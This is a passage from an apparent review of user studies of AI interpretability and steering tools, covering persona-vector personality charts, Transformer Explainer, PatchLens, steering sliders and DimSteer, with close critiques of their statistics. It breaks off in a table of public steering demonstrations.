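People who set up their own chatbot write a system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a chart meant to preview the personality a system prompt will produce.

The chart depends on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using them both to steer a trait and to monitor it, and the chart only monitors. For empathy in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the researchers computed the vector as follows:

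1. A second language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one of each pair asking for empathy and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job.
2. Llama answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 400 responses.
3. A third model rated the empathy in each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped responses on the wrong side of 50.
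4. They averaged the activations over each response and then over each group. The empathetic average minus the detached average is the persona vector v.

To score a new system prompt, the tool takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and computes

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and a = (2, 1), then s = (6 + 4)/25 = 0.4. The tool divides this by the highest score it obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. If that was 0.8, the chart shows "empathetic" at 50%. A negative score appears under "unempathetic" instead.

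The results appear in a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges in which each wedge extends further out the more strongly the model is expected to show that trait. An inner ring marks desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. The traits form eight pairs of opposites, including honest and sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) and truthful and hallucinatory (making things up).

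To check the scores, the researchers generated system prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. So the chart was least reliable about whether the chatbot would make things up, one of the things a user most needs to know. The check also shows only that scores rise when a prompt asks for more of a trait, not that the chatbot then behaves that way in conversation.

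### Eighty people design a chatbot

Eighty people recruited online wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. They predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 of them saw the chart for their prompt, and the others saw a list of trait definitions. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for up to ten minutes and go back to change the prompt.

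Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with the persona scores and found significant differences on 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and less serious and sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

There are reasons to doubt the scores used to judge participants' predictions. A participant who rated empathy at 8 out of 10 was counted as predicting a score of 0.6, meaning 60% of the highest score from prompts designed to be extreme. Participants hadn't been told about that scale. The researchers also noticed that short prompts got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote a long prompt could seem to have overestimated its effect. This wouldn't explain why participants underestimated seriousness, which was the largest gap. But participants rated each pair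 of opposites, such as funny and serious, on a single scale. The 11 errors therefore come from eight ratings, and three pairs of errors, such as "too funny" and "not serious enough", partly count the same mistake twice.

People's predictions correlated positively with the scores on every trait, at 0.68 for empathy. They evidently had a fair idea of which prompts would produce a warmer chatbot, even if the scores they predicted were inaccurate.

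The chart made no detectable difference to what people did. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Measure | Without chart | With chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different system prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .78 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .45 |
| Satisfaction with the final character (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .32 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |

The final chatbots had similar persona scores in both groups, and people were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But participants made their trait predictions only once, before the chart appeared, so the study measured their confidence in predicting behaviour, but not whether the chart improved their predictions.

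The task also left little room for improvement. Karny and colleagues point out that most sensible prompts for an emotional-support chatbot will produce something acceptable. People without the chart were already close to the top of the satisfaction scale. With 80 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller benefits.

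Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. One had asked for honesty and noticed that the chart gave it little weight. "Then the bot presented false information", the participant wrote. The chart is meant to give this kind of warning, but this is one case, and the participant doesn't seem to have been able to use the warning to fix the problem.

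### What is the extra trust worth?

The difference in trust is the study's only significant benefit apart from the ratings of the chart itself, and the evidence for it is weak. Of the questionnaire's ten comparisons between the groups, only this one had a p-value below .05. If the chart had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one such result. Three of the ten were checks made before anyone saw the chart, and three measured change over the session. For the four final ratings alone, the chance is about 19%, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below .0125.

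A more direct test is to compare how much trust rose in each group, and the rise was not detectably larger in the group with the chart (p = .44). That group had reported somewhat more trust before the chart appeared, and although that earlier difference wasn't significant, it could account for part of the final gap. The null result doesn't prove that the chart had no effect on trust, because subtracting one noisy rating from another makes change hard to measure. Comparing final trust after adjusting for starting trust would be a better test than either comparison.

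Both groups ended up with similar chatbots, so the extra trust, if real, was not a response to a better one. People with the chart were also no more confident that they could predict bad behaviour. As with TalkTuner, extra trust is a benefit only if the chatbot is trustworthy, and a group average can't show whether trust rose for the trustworthy ones.

Karny and colleagues argue that transparency can support informed consent even where it gives people no more control. That aim is reasonable, but informed consent requires an accurate chart that people understand, and the study did not test the chart's accuracy or people's understanding of it on real conversations. In an interview for MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn concluded more modestly from the result that "transparency alone is not enough".

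### Scoring people against the chart

In a follow-up with 246 people, the same team did ask for predictions while a chart was on the screen. Participants used two supplied system prompts instead of writing their own, one for an ordinary assistant and one for a bold character willing to play any role. Both ran on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Everyone's first session had no chart. For the second, Karny and colleagues randomly gave each person a list of definitions, a fixed chart based on the system prompt, or a live chart that updated after every message and pointed out the largest change.

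Participants rated six traits before and after a ten-minute chat. The researchers put these ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and measured how far they were from the activation scores. In the first session the typical error was 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as rating a trait at +0.8 when its score is +0.15. Participants' ratings were slightly further from the scores after the chat than before it.

In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one. On the main measure, which compared final ratings with the average score over the conversation, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. Errors were 0.32 smaller with the live chart than with the fixed one (p = .037). Most of the benefit came with the role-playing character, whose scores fluctuated more. The charts had their largest effect, 0.49, on the ratings people made before chatting, but people could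 see the chart while making those ratings.

The correct answers in this study are the numbers on the chart, so it doesn't clearly supply the performance result that the first study lacked. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation and could not simply copy one reading. But combining many readings shows only that people can follow the chart. If a live chart displayed random numbers and the researchers scored people against those same numbers, its users would also beat people who couldn't see it.

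One participant had the live chart but chose to judge the replies by reading them, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's score on the chart was negative throughout, averaging −0.38, so the study counted this rating as one of the worst possible misjudgements. Yet the researchers themselves describe the replies as supportive on the surface, so it is not clear that the participant was wrong and the chart right.

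The other participant had a fixed chart that showed mild empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". This impression matched the hidden score computed from the model's activations, which had dropped to −0.65 when the conversation turned to retirement savings. But the empathy score may fall whenever a question calls for a factual answer, whatever the chatbot's manner. The researchers had three people check how strongly 60 system prompts called for each trait, and their estimates were within about one point out of ten on average, but these people did not check the chatbot's replies. Ratings of the conversations by independent readers would provide a way to check the chart's scores.

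The follow-up also weakens the earlier finding about trust. Trust rose by 0.27 points among people without a chart but did not rise among those with one, the opposite of what the first study would suggest. Self-rated ability to predict the chatbot also rose only among people without a chart, by 0.41 points. Karny and colleagues interpret this to mean that the charts limited overconfidence. They could be right, but a significant rise in one group and none in the others doesn't establish that the groups differ.

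### Teaching people how a transformer works

Someone who can't predict a particular chatbot may still learn how language models work in general. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the user's browser. The page shows how data flows from the typed text through the model's layers to the probabilities of the next token. Users can enter their own text, open each step to see the calculation, and change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A 20-step guide takes them through the page.

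In the evaluation, 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI each spent up to 45 minutes studying the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video. They then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back at the material. The tool's users got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group (p = .021 for each comparison). Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored about as low as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people think they understand more than they do.

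This is the best evidence in this area that a display of a model's internals can teach people something, but it has weaknesses. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about .04. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, partly for failing questions about the resource they had been given. Those questions differed between groups, so they may have removed more of the weaker learners from one group than from another.

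The tool's advantage may not come from showing the model's internals, either. The tool differed from the blog and the video in its live numbers, but also in its interactivity, guide and continuous diagram. Its users rated the guide as the most helpful feature, and 26 of the 30 named interactivity as helpful. They scored significantly higher than blog readers on output probabilities, which they could change with sliders for temperature and similar settings. Those settings affect how a token is chosen after the network has finished its calculation.

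### Reading an activation and replacing it

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let non-experts investigate why a model gave a particular answer, which a diagram of a transformer doesn't explain. They could apply two techniques that researchers use to models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

The first is the logit lens. In simplified form, a model's last step multiplies its final activation h by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

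p = softmax(Wh).

The logit lens applies the same step to activations from earlier layers, as if the model ended there. When Llama 3.1 70B processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20. That activation evidently contains some information about the tower's location, but the lens doesn't show whether the model uses it to answer.

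In a workshop held before the tool was designed, thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens. One gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student had found a possible trace of a stereotype but couldn't tell what to conclude from it. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens revealed.

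Activation patching is such a test, and it takes three runs:

1. The model reads the Eiffel Tower sentence, and the tool saves the activation at "Tower" in layer 20.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and answers "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum sentence again, but at layer 20 the tool replaces the activation at the last piece of "Colosseum" with the saved one.

The answer changes to "Paris", so the saved activation carried enough information to change it. The result doesn't show that the information is stored only there, or that the same replacement would work with other landmarks. Researchers repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of sentences before drawing a general conclusion.

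PatchLens shows the logit-lens readings in a grid, with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer. The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one sentence's grid to the other's.

### An inconclusive comparison

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, and analysed the results of 61. After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The 32 PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and the 29 Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% interval −2.78 to 0.34).

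The interval runs from a disadvantage of almost three questions for PatchLens to an advantage of about a third of a question. It includes zero, so Transformer Explainer wasn't clearly better, but the tools may still not teach equally well. The result is evidence against a large advantage for PatchLens. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so Lincroft and colleagues claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

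The estimate also depends on choices about the data. One question had answers written in terms of the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial avoids. Without that question, the difference shrinks to −0.91 out of 12. Including six people the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to get into the study, shrinks it to −0.54 out of 13. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for this and another imbalance left the estimate almost unchanged, at −1.28. The PatchLens group scored lower in every analysis, and every interval included zero.

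Even a clear result would not have shown whether either tool taught people anything, because nobody took the test before using a tool and no group took it without one. Both groups did better than guessing, which would give about three correct answers, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI several times a week and may have known some of the answers. Including a no-tool group can considerably change how results are interpreted. Lincroft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with interactive tutorials in which participants' scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no tutorial.

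The questions covered only things that either tool could teach, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers and why it has a maximum input length. This made the comparison fairer, but participants could not earn points for understanding activation patching or learning to trace an answer through the layers. The test therefore provides little evidence about the skill that sets PatchLens apart, and the knowledge scores don't fully support the paper's conclusion that mechanistic interpretability "can teach".

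### More experiments and less effort

The two groups differed far more in how they used the tools than in their scores. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many reused a form of question from the tutorial with their own content. One told the model that cats are made up of small mice, then had it complete a similar sentence about dogs, a sensible way to test whether it follows the pattern or the facts.

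The tools differed in how much their design encouraged users to experiment. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one's own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its users never ran another. Running more experiments may help people learn, but it isn't evidence that they understood the results. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work".

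PatchLens users also reported less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. The difference (p = .009) would remain significant after correcting for all four ratings of the experience, unlike the trust result from the personality chart. PatchLens users more often had trouble operating the interface, while 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of PatchLens users. Since PatchLens taught very few technical terms, the lower effort could reflect easier material rather than a better display.

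PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did (an average of 3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Neither difference is reliable. When the researchers converted both measures to the same range, PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on one. The conversion is rough, because a rating of 3 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects to get half the questions right. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. The ratings therefore give some indication of who understood more, but they are a poor way to choose between the tools.

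## Do steering sliders serve people better than prompts?

Steering sliders let people change what a model writes. People can already do that by typing a prompt, so a slider is useful only if it produces better text, or the same text with less effort. Two trials from 2026 compared sliders with typed prompts. In the first, replies from steered chatbots matched people's stated preferences more closely than replies from an unsteered one, though the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. In the second, people using sliders reported far less effort and finished sooner. In both trials, only the participants judged the quality of the text.

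### Three ways to set the steering strength

Bo and colleagues ran their trial on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. To make a steering vector for cost, they had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 replies for someone looking for luxury and a similar number for someone on a budget. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two sets apart, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors in the 32 layers where the probes were most accurate.

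The researchers picked Gemma 2 9B because it still responds to prompts while steering is on. Of the five models they tested, it was the only one whose replies about cost changed significantly when they added a sentence asking for luxury or economy. Participants could therefore correct a badly steered chatbot by typing.

The trial compared four chatbots. Three used steering, with a strength between −100 and 100, and differed in how they set it:

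- **Slider:** Participants set the strength themselves and could change it at any time.
- **Calibration:** Before the conversation, participants compared two replies written at different strengths. Suppose the strengths are −40 and 40, and someone slightly prefers the second reply. The first strength then moves to the midpoint, 0, and the person compares again. If the replies at 0 and 40 now seem about equally good, the chatbot uses 20.
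- **Learning:** Software estimated from each message how dissatisfied the participant was and in which direction, then adjusted the strength. A complaint that gifts were too expensive would move it towards budget.
- **Prompting:** This chatbot had no steering, and participants typed any preferences they wanted to mention.

The 14 participants first rated their preferences, then used each chatbot for a different task. They shopped for a gift (budget or luxury), planned a holiday (touristy or hipster), looked for a restaurant (Asian or American) and chose recipes (for children or adults). To score a reply about gifts, the researchers calculated

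effect = similarity to luxury reviews − similarity to budget reviews.

A reply with similarities of 0.42 and 0.30 would score 0.12. The table shows how well these scores correlated with the steering strength and with people's stated preferences.

| Chatbot | Correlation with steering strength | Correlation with stated preference | Strength on the preferred side of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 | 86% |
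| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Learning | 0.40 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Prompting | – | 0.11 | – |

### How much do 14 people show?

Bo and colleagues almost certainly counted each conversation turn as a separate observation when they calculated the correlations with preference. They report p-values below .001 for the slider and calibration, .06 for learning and .52 for prompting, which can't come from 14 data points. A correlation of 0.26 among 14 people has a p-value of about .37, and it would take about 53 data points to get .06. The learning chatbot's 14 conversations had 83 turns, and the researchers dropped the first two turns of each to give the chatbot time to adapt, which leaves 55.

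Turns in the same conversation aren't independent. A participant who likes luxury has the same stated preference on every turn, and a chatbot that has recommended one expensive shop will probably recommend another. Six replies to one person are therefore much weaker evidence than replies to six different people. With 14 independent data points, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about .10, and a correlation of 0.59 a p-value of about .03. These p-values are only a guide, because averaging each person's replies would remove some noise and could make the correlations stronger.

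The prompting baseline, which every other chatbot is compared with, may be even smaller. Two of its 14 conversations seem to be missing. The reported average of 5.25 turns is possible with 12 conversations (63 turns in total) but not with 14 (73.5 turns). The baseline's p-value also fits 12 conversations better than 14.

The researchers tested each correlation against zero but not against the others, and then concluded that the steered chatbots outperformed prompting. A rough calculation comparing each steered chatbot with prompting, treating every turn as independent, gives p-values of about .05 for the slider, .007 for calibration and .5 for learning. If each chatbot has only 14 independent data points, the values for the slider and calibration rise to about .4 and .2. The results favour two of the three steered chatbots, but the trial is too small to rule out chance.

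Each correlation also combines four tasks, with only three or four people per task for each chatbot. Without steering, Gemma's suggestions leaned towards adults, and so did most participants' recipe preferences. A chatbot could therefore match many people on the recipe task without adapting to them, and a small imbalance in who did which task could shift the results.

### Measuring the reply with the slider's own scale

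A bigger study would still have a problem with its outcome measure. Participants rated themselves on a scale from budget to luxury, the slider covered the same range, and the score measured whether replies sounded more like reviews of cheap or expensive places. Someone who had just rated themselves 8 out of 10 for luxury could set the slider to about the same place without thinking about the gift, whereas people typing prompts to the baseline had to decide for themselves to mention cost.

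If someone asks the baseline for a handmade present for a sister who collects teapots and gets a good suggestion, the score doesn't reflect whether the present suits her interest in teapots. Steering can also raise the score by changing the wording alone. In a test without participants, a model steered and prompted towards luxury used the phrase "the most exquisite and indulgent camping supplies". This wording sounds luxurious whether or not the supplies listed are any better.

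The results show that steering can keep a conversation close to a preference without the user having to repeat it, which is what Bo and colleagues designed it to do. They acknowledge that their baseline was relatively weak because it gave people no help in describing their preferences. They wanted it to resemble an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison is relevant to people who use one, but it can't separate the benefit of steering from the benefit of being reminded that cost matters.

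### Why calibration worked when its steering didn't

The calibration chatbot's replies matched people's preferences better than those of any other chatbot, yet they had almost no correlation with the steering strength that calibration had chosen. Bo and colleagues attribute this to what people typed. For one participant, calibration chose a steering strength of −75, well towards budget. The participant was unhappy with the results and repeatedly asked for something more luxurious, with messages such as "how about reputable or designer options".

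A reply's position can be treated as the steering strength plus whatever the user's typing adds. If two people both want 60, and calibration gives one of them −40 and the other 60, the first has to add 100 by typing and the second adds nothing. Both get replies at 60, although their steering strengths have opposite signs. With enough cases like the first, replies would correlate with people's preferences but not with their steering strengths.

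If this explanation is right, typing accounts for part of calibration's 0.59 correlation. But it doesn't explain why typing achieved so little in the baseline, where the correlation was 0.11. Perhaps calibration taught people what to ask for by showing them pairs of replies whose suggestions differed in cost. Suggestions that are clearly too cheap may also be easier to correct than ones that are merely bland. The correlation of 0.04 may also be due to chance. With 14 independent data points, its 95% interval would run from about −0.50 to 0.56, so the steering may have worked normally.

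### What people thought of the steered chatbots

Participants' ratings of satisfaction, control and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ reliably between any steered chatbot and the baseline. However, participants expected all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better than the baseline would. The study had only one session, so it couldn't test that expectation.

Bo and colleagues noticed that people tended to like one steered chatbot and not the others, so they compared each person's favourite, the one rated highest for likelihood of use, with the baseline. Six people preferred the slider, five learning and three calibration. The favourite was ahead of the baseline on likelihood of use in 75% of comparisons (p = .07) and on satisfaction in 77% (p = .04). But this comparison favours steering, because if all four chatbots were equally good and the ratings were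 random, the best of the three steered ones would still beat the baseline 75% of the time.

The interviews give better evidence that people prefer different controls. Some liked the slider because they could set one preference with it and type the rest. One person preferred to let the learning chatbot work out what they wanted, but another said its running estimate "felt judgy". A third doubted that the chatbot's scale for the slider numbers matched their own.

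### Finding sliders in the model's own drafts

Bo and colleagues chose the preferences in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, instead let the controls depend on what the user is writing. Their tool places sliders beside a draft from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and creates them as follows:

1. The model writes 30 drafts for the same prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ.
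2. The tool records the activations at layer 21 and averages them over each draft, which gives one vector per draft.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these 30 vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and then a third.
4. A second model, Llama 3 8B, reads drafts from both ends of each direction, names the main difference in one or two words, and decides which end has more of it.
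5. The tool removes sliders with near-duplicate names.

In two dimensions, three drafts with activations (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 2) would differ only along the direction (2, 1), so that direction would be the first component. A component may not correspond to a single idea. If the formal drafts are also longer, one slider may change both formality and length.

Moving the sliders changes the activation h at each new token to

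h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, each v is a direction scaled to length 1, and each α is a slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v₁ = (1, 0). With the slider at 0.5, the tool adds 5 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), and h′ is (5.5, 4). At the end of the slider, it adds (7.5, 0), a push one and a half times as long as the activation itself. Multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps the push in proportion, so a slider position has the same relative strength at every token.

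Users can also type the name of a missing quality. The tool then builds a steering vector from contrasting descriptions of it, much as researchers build persona vectors.

### Much less effort

Sixteen people with prompting experience revised five drafts with each of two interfaces, steering sliders and a chat window running the same model. Half used the sliders first. Four of the prompts were the same for everyone, including a description of a night market and an urgent message about a software crash, and each person supplied the fifth. The researchers asked people in the slider condition to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions.

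The table gives the medians. Workload combines five ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 5.70 minutes | 3.20 minutes |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Perceived success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| The text could match what I had in mind (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 |

All 16 participants reported a lower workload with the sliders, and all 16 finished sooner on average. Differences this consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance. People made slightly more revisions with the sliders, but each revision took about 0.7 minutes, compared with 1.6 minutes with prompts, even though they waited an average of 15 seconds for the new text after each slider change.

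Although the sixteen participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, their times ranged only from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompts and from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders. People with different standards and typing speeds would normally vary more than that, so something about how the sessions ran may also have influenced when they stopped.

Mallavarapu and Gu asked people using the sliders not to type, so that they could isolate the sliders' effect. This also makes the effort result less surprising, because one group had to compose instructions and the other mostly didn't. Buttons labelled "more formal" and "more urgent" might have reduced effort just as much. People may also have finished sooner because one to three sliders gave them fewer things to try, and we can't tell from the study whether that was the reason or they reached a good draft faster. Five of the 16 participants created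 their own slider, so the ones provided evidently didn't cover everything they wanted.

### Was the text as good?

Participants rated their success at a median of 6 out of 7 with both interfaces, and the difference was not significant (p = .51). Mallavarapu and Gu describe this as comparable success, but it can't establish that the texts were equally good. Nobody else scored the texts, and someone who accepts a mediocre draft after three minutes may feel as successful as someone who works on a draft for six. Ratings this high also leave little room for a better score, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference.

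People's choices between the interfaces were less one-sided than their workload ratings. Fourteen of the 16 said the sliders took less effort, but only 11 preferred them overall, short of the 13 needed for statistical significance (p = .21). Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, and the group split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Several wanted to use both together, which the full tool allows, so the trial may underestimate how much control people would feel with it.

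The sliders were also imprecise. Participants mostly agreed that the labels described the changes, but their median agreement that the sliders changed nothing else was only 4.5 out of 7. Thirteen participants used a view that highlighted the differences between versions. Some labels are also vague. A slider called "Tone", unlike one called "Formality", has no obvious direction, so people would need to read the sample text at each end to know which way to drag it.

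### Would people have asked for the same changes?

DimSteer is meant to help people recognise changes they wouldn't have thought of. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have come up with those changes when writing a prompt. For the storm description, the tool produced a slider labelled "Dissonance". One participant liked it and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

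That is a good example of what the tool can do, but the overall result depends on people's guesses about what they would have done, and people judge this poorly once they have seen the answer. Many of the labels were also ordinary, such as "Formality", "Urgency" and "Directness", and experienced users of AI writing tools might well mention them unaided.

The trial collected better evidence than these guesses, because participants wrote down what they meant to change before they saw the sliders. One wanted "more seriousness" and then recognised "Formality" as what they had meant. Another wanted a message to be more "straight to the point" and found "Directness". Both had already asked for the change the slider offered. Counting how often the written intentions matched the sliders would show how much the tool added, but Mallavarapu and Gu give only examples.

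The two other DimSteer studies suggest that the labels were easier to think of than the 16 participants believed. In a follow-up, eight new people compared DimSteer's labels for the four shared prompts with labels suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot model. They said they would have thought of DimSteer's labels 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna's 68% of the time. They found the two kinds of label about equally useful (81% and 84%). DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%), which gives some support to the idea behind the tool. But the participants only read the labels and never moved a slider, so they couldn't tell whether the controls worked.

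The other study tested an earlier version of the method for finding sliders. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) showed eight annotators 20 writing prompts and asked which "magic sliders" they would want for each. The researchers then compared these requests with the labels of the top two components. On average over repeated runs, 72.8% of the labels matched something that people had asked for. The labels covered 43.6% of each annotator's requests for a prompt, out of a maximum of 51.7% possible with two labels.

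The two trials give conflicting reasons for favoring the same kind of sliders. The annotator study presents them as useful because people ask for them unprompted, while the DimSteer trial presents them as useful because people wouldn't have asked for them. Both could be true, since asking people to list sliders encourages them to think about style, and revising a draft may not. But the annotator study included all four of DimSteer's shared prompts, and it makes the answers of those 15 people hard to take at face value.

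The match rate of 72.8% is also generous. The researchers counted a match whenever a language model judged two phrases similar enough. In the one run they examined in detail, counting only identical wording would have given a rate of 25%. The annotators produced 245 different requests, or at least 12 per prompt on average, so a common label like "Formality" had many chances to match. It would help to know the match rate for a single pair of labels used on every prompt.

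One comparison in the annotator study does favour using activations. When the researchers applied the same analysis to a numerical summary of the drafts' text instead, only 38.4% of labels matched, and many of the components reflected length or shared vocabulary. But the study didn't test the simpler option of having a language model read the 30 drafts and list how they differ.

Annotators also read text steered towards each end of a slider and rated how well it fitted the label. They gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 75.6% of cases. They never rated text with a wrong label, so some of the high ratings may come from annotators seeing whatever the label suggested. The method took activations from the second-to-last layer, whereas DimSteer used layer 21, so these results don't directly validate the sliders in the later trial. In early tests, the components also steered text more weakly than vectors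 built from contrasting examples.

### When researchers set the strength

In April 2026, Labarta and colleagues searched for earlier work that measured how steering affects people and found only two studies. One was *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for finding and steering SAE features. In its evaluation, 12 people reported how usable the tool was, not whether they controlled the model better.

The other study was much larger. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered text written by a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight strengths. They collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who judged how emotional and how comprehensible the text was. Moderate steering made the intended emotion stronger while the text stayed comprehensible.

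The effect of steering varied widely between emotions. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings is associated with steering strength after other sources are set aside, was 0.62 for disgust and 0.54 for fear, but only 0.04 for surprise. A user who moved a surprise slider from one end to the other might hardly notice a difference. Asking participants for their opinions of an interface would not reveal this so clearly.

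A calibration study in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) took a similar approach, but with conversations instead of a fixed text. In it, 297 people judged chatbots steered to seek more or less of a relationship with the user. In one task, people talked to four versions at once and ranked them separately by how strongly each sought a relationship and by personal preference. Separate rankings are sensible because people may not prefer the strongest setting.

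In both studies, the researchers chose the steering strengths. They tested whether people can perceive the effects of steering, and a slider is useful only if they can. They didn't test whether people can find the setting they want, or whether writing a prompt would work better. The table compares these studies with those in which participants did the steering themselves.

| What the steering changed | People | Who set the strength | What the study measured |
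|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences in a chatbot's suggestions | 14 | Participants or software | Similarity to reviews, ratings, interviews |
| Style of a draft | 16 | Participants | Time, revisions, ratings of effort, success and control |
| Components of CLIP | 8 | Participants | Predictions corrected, number of attempts, interviews |
| SAE features in a language model | 12 | Participants | Ratings of usability |
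| Emotion in text | 190 | Researchers | Perceived emotion, comprehensibility |
| Relationship-seeking in a chatbot | 297 | Researchers | Perceived relationship-seeking, coherence, preference |

The CLIP experiment by Labarta and colleagues was the only one in which people steered towards a known right answer, although everyone reached it. The interviews suggest that people might want a slider because it lets them see the model respond. After using the controls, six of the eight participants said they trusted the explanations for this reason, and not just because the explanations sounded plausible. But participants always used the sliders second, so growing familiarity with the task could also explain the change. A prediction that flips when someone switches off a component is better evidence than a plausible label, at least for that one picture.

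Other trials have used sliders that don't change the model's activations. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gave 60 people personality sliders that wrote their settings into the prompt, and *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared adjustable prompts with ordinary ones in a trial with 12 people. Such sliders could offer much of the convenience that DimSteer's participants liked, and they may do less damage to the text. In the automated tests of *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49 for coherence and prompted text scored about 88.

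### Letting other people judge

The studies with larger samples asked people to judge text that researchers had steered, while the studies of sliders mostly asked people to judge their own experience. *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) came closer to an independent comparison of steering with prompting by having listeners choose between a steered music clip and a prompted one. For changes from rock to classical, practised musicians chose the steered clip 80.5% of the time. The listeners hadn't made the clips themselves, so their choices couldn't be biased by the effort of making them or by enjoyment of a slider. But the experiment compared only finished clips, so it doesn't show that a musician with a slider would produce a better clip than one who could keep rewording the prompt.

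The DimSteer trial could have tested this for writing with little extra work. Each of the 16 participants revised drafts for the same five prompts with both interfaces, which should have produced 80 pairs of finished texts. Participants had also written down what they wanted to change before they began. Readers who didn't know which interface each text came from could have chosen the text in each pair that better met the stated goal. If they chose the slider versions about half the time, that would suggest the two and a half minutes saved per draft were a real advantage, while a clear preference for the prompted versions would suggest that people using sliders had accepted worse texts.

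## What did people do with public steering demonstrations?

Several organisations have put steered models online for anyone to try. Visitors asked whatever they liked and left when they wanted, whereas participants in the slider trials worked on set tasks. Most published accounts come from those organisations, and the rest come from a few outsiders who posted their conversations or ran their own tests.

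| Demonstration | Model | What visitors could change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude (May 2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | Only their own messages | Closed after about 24 hours |
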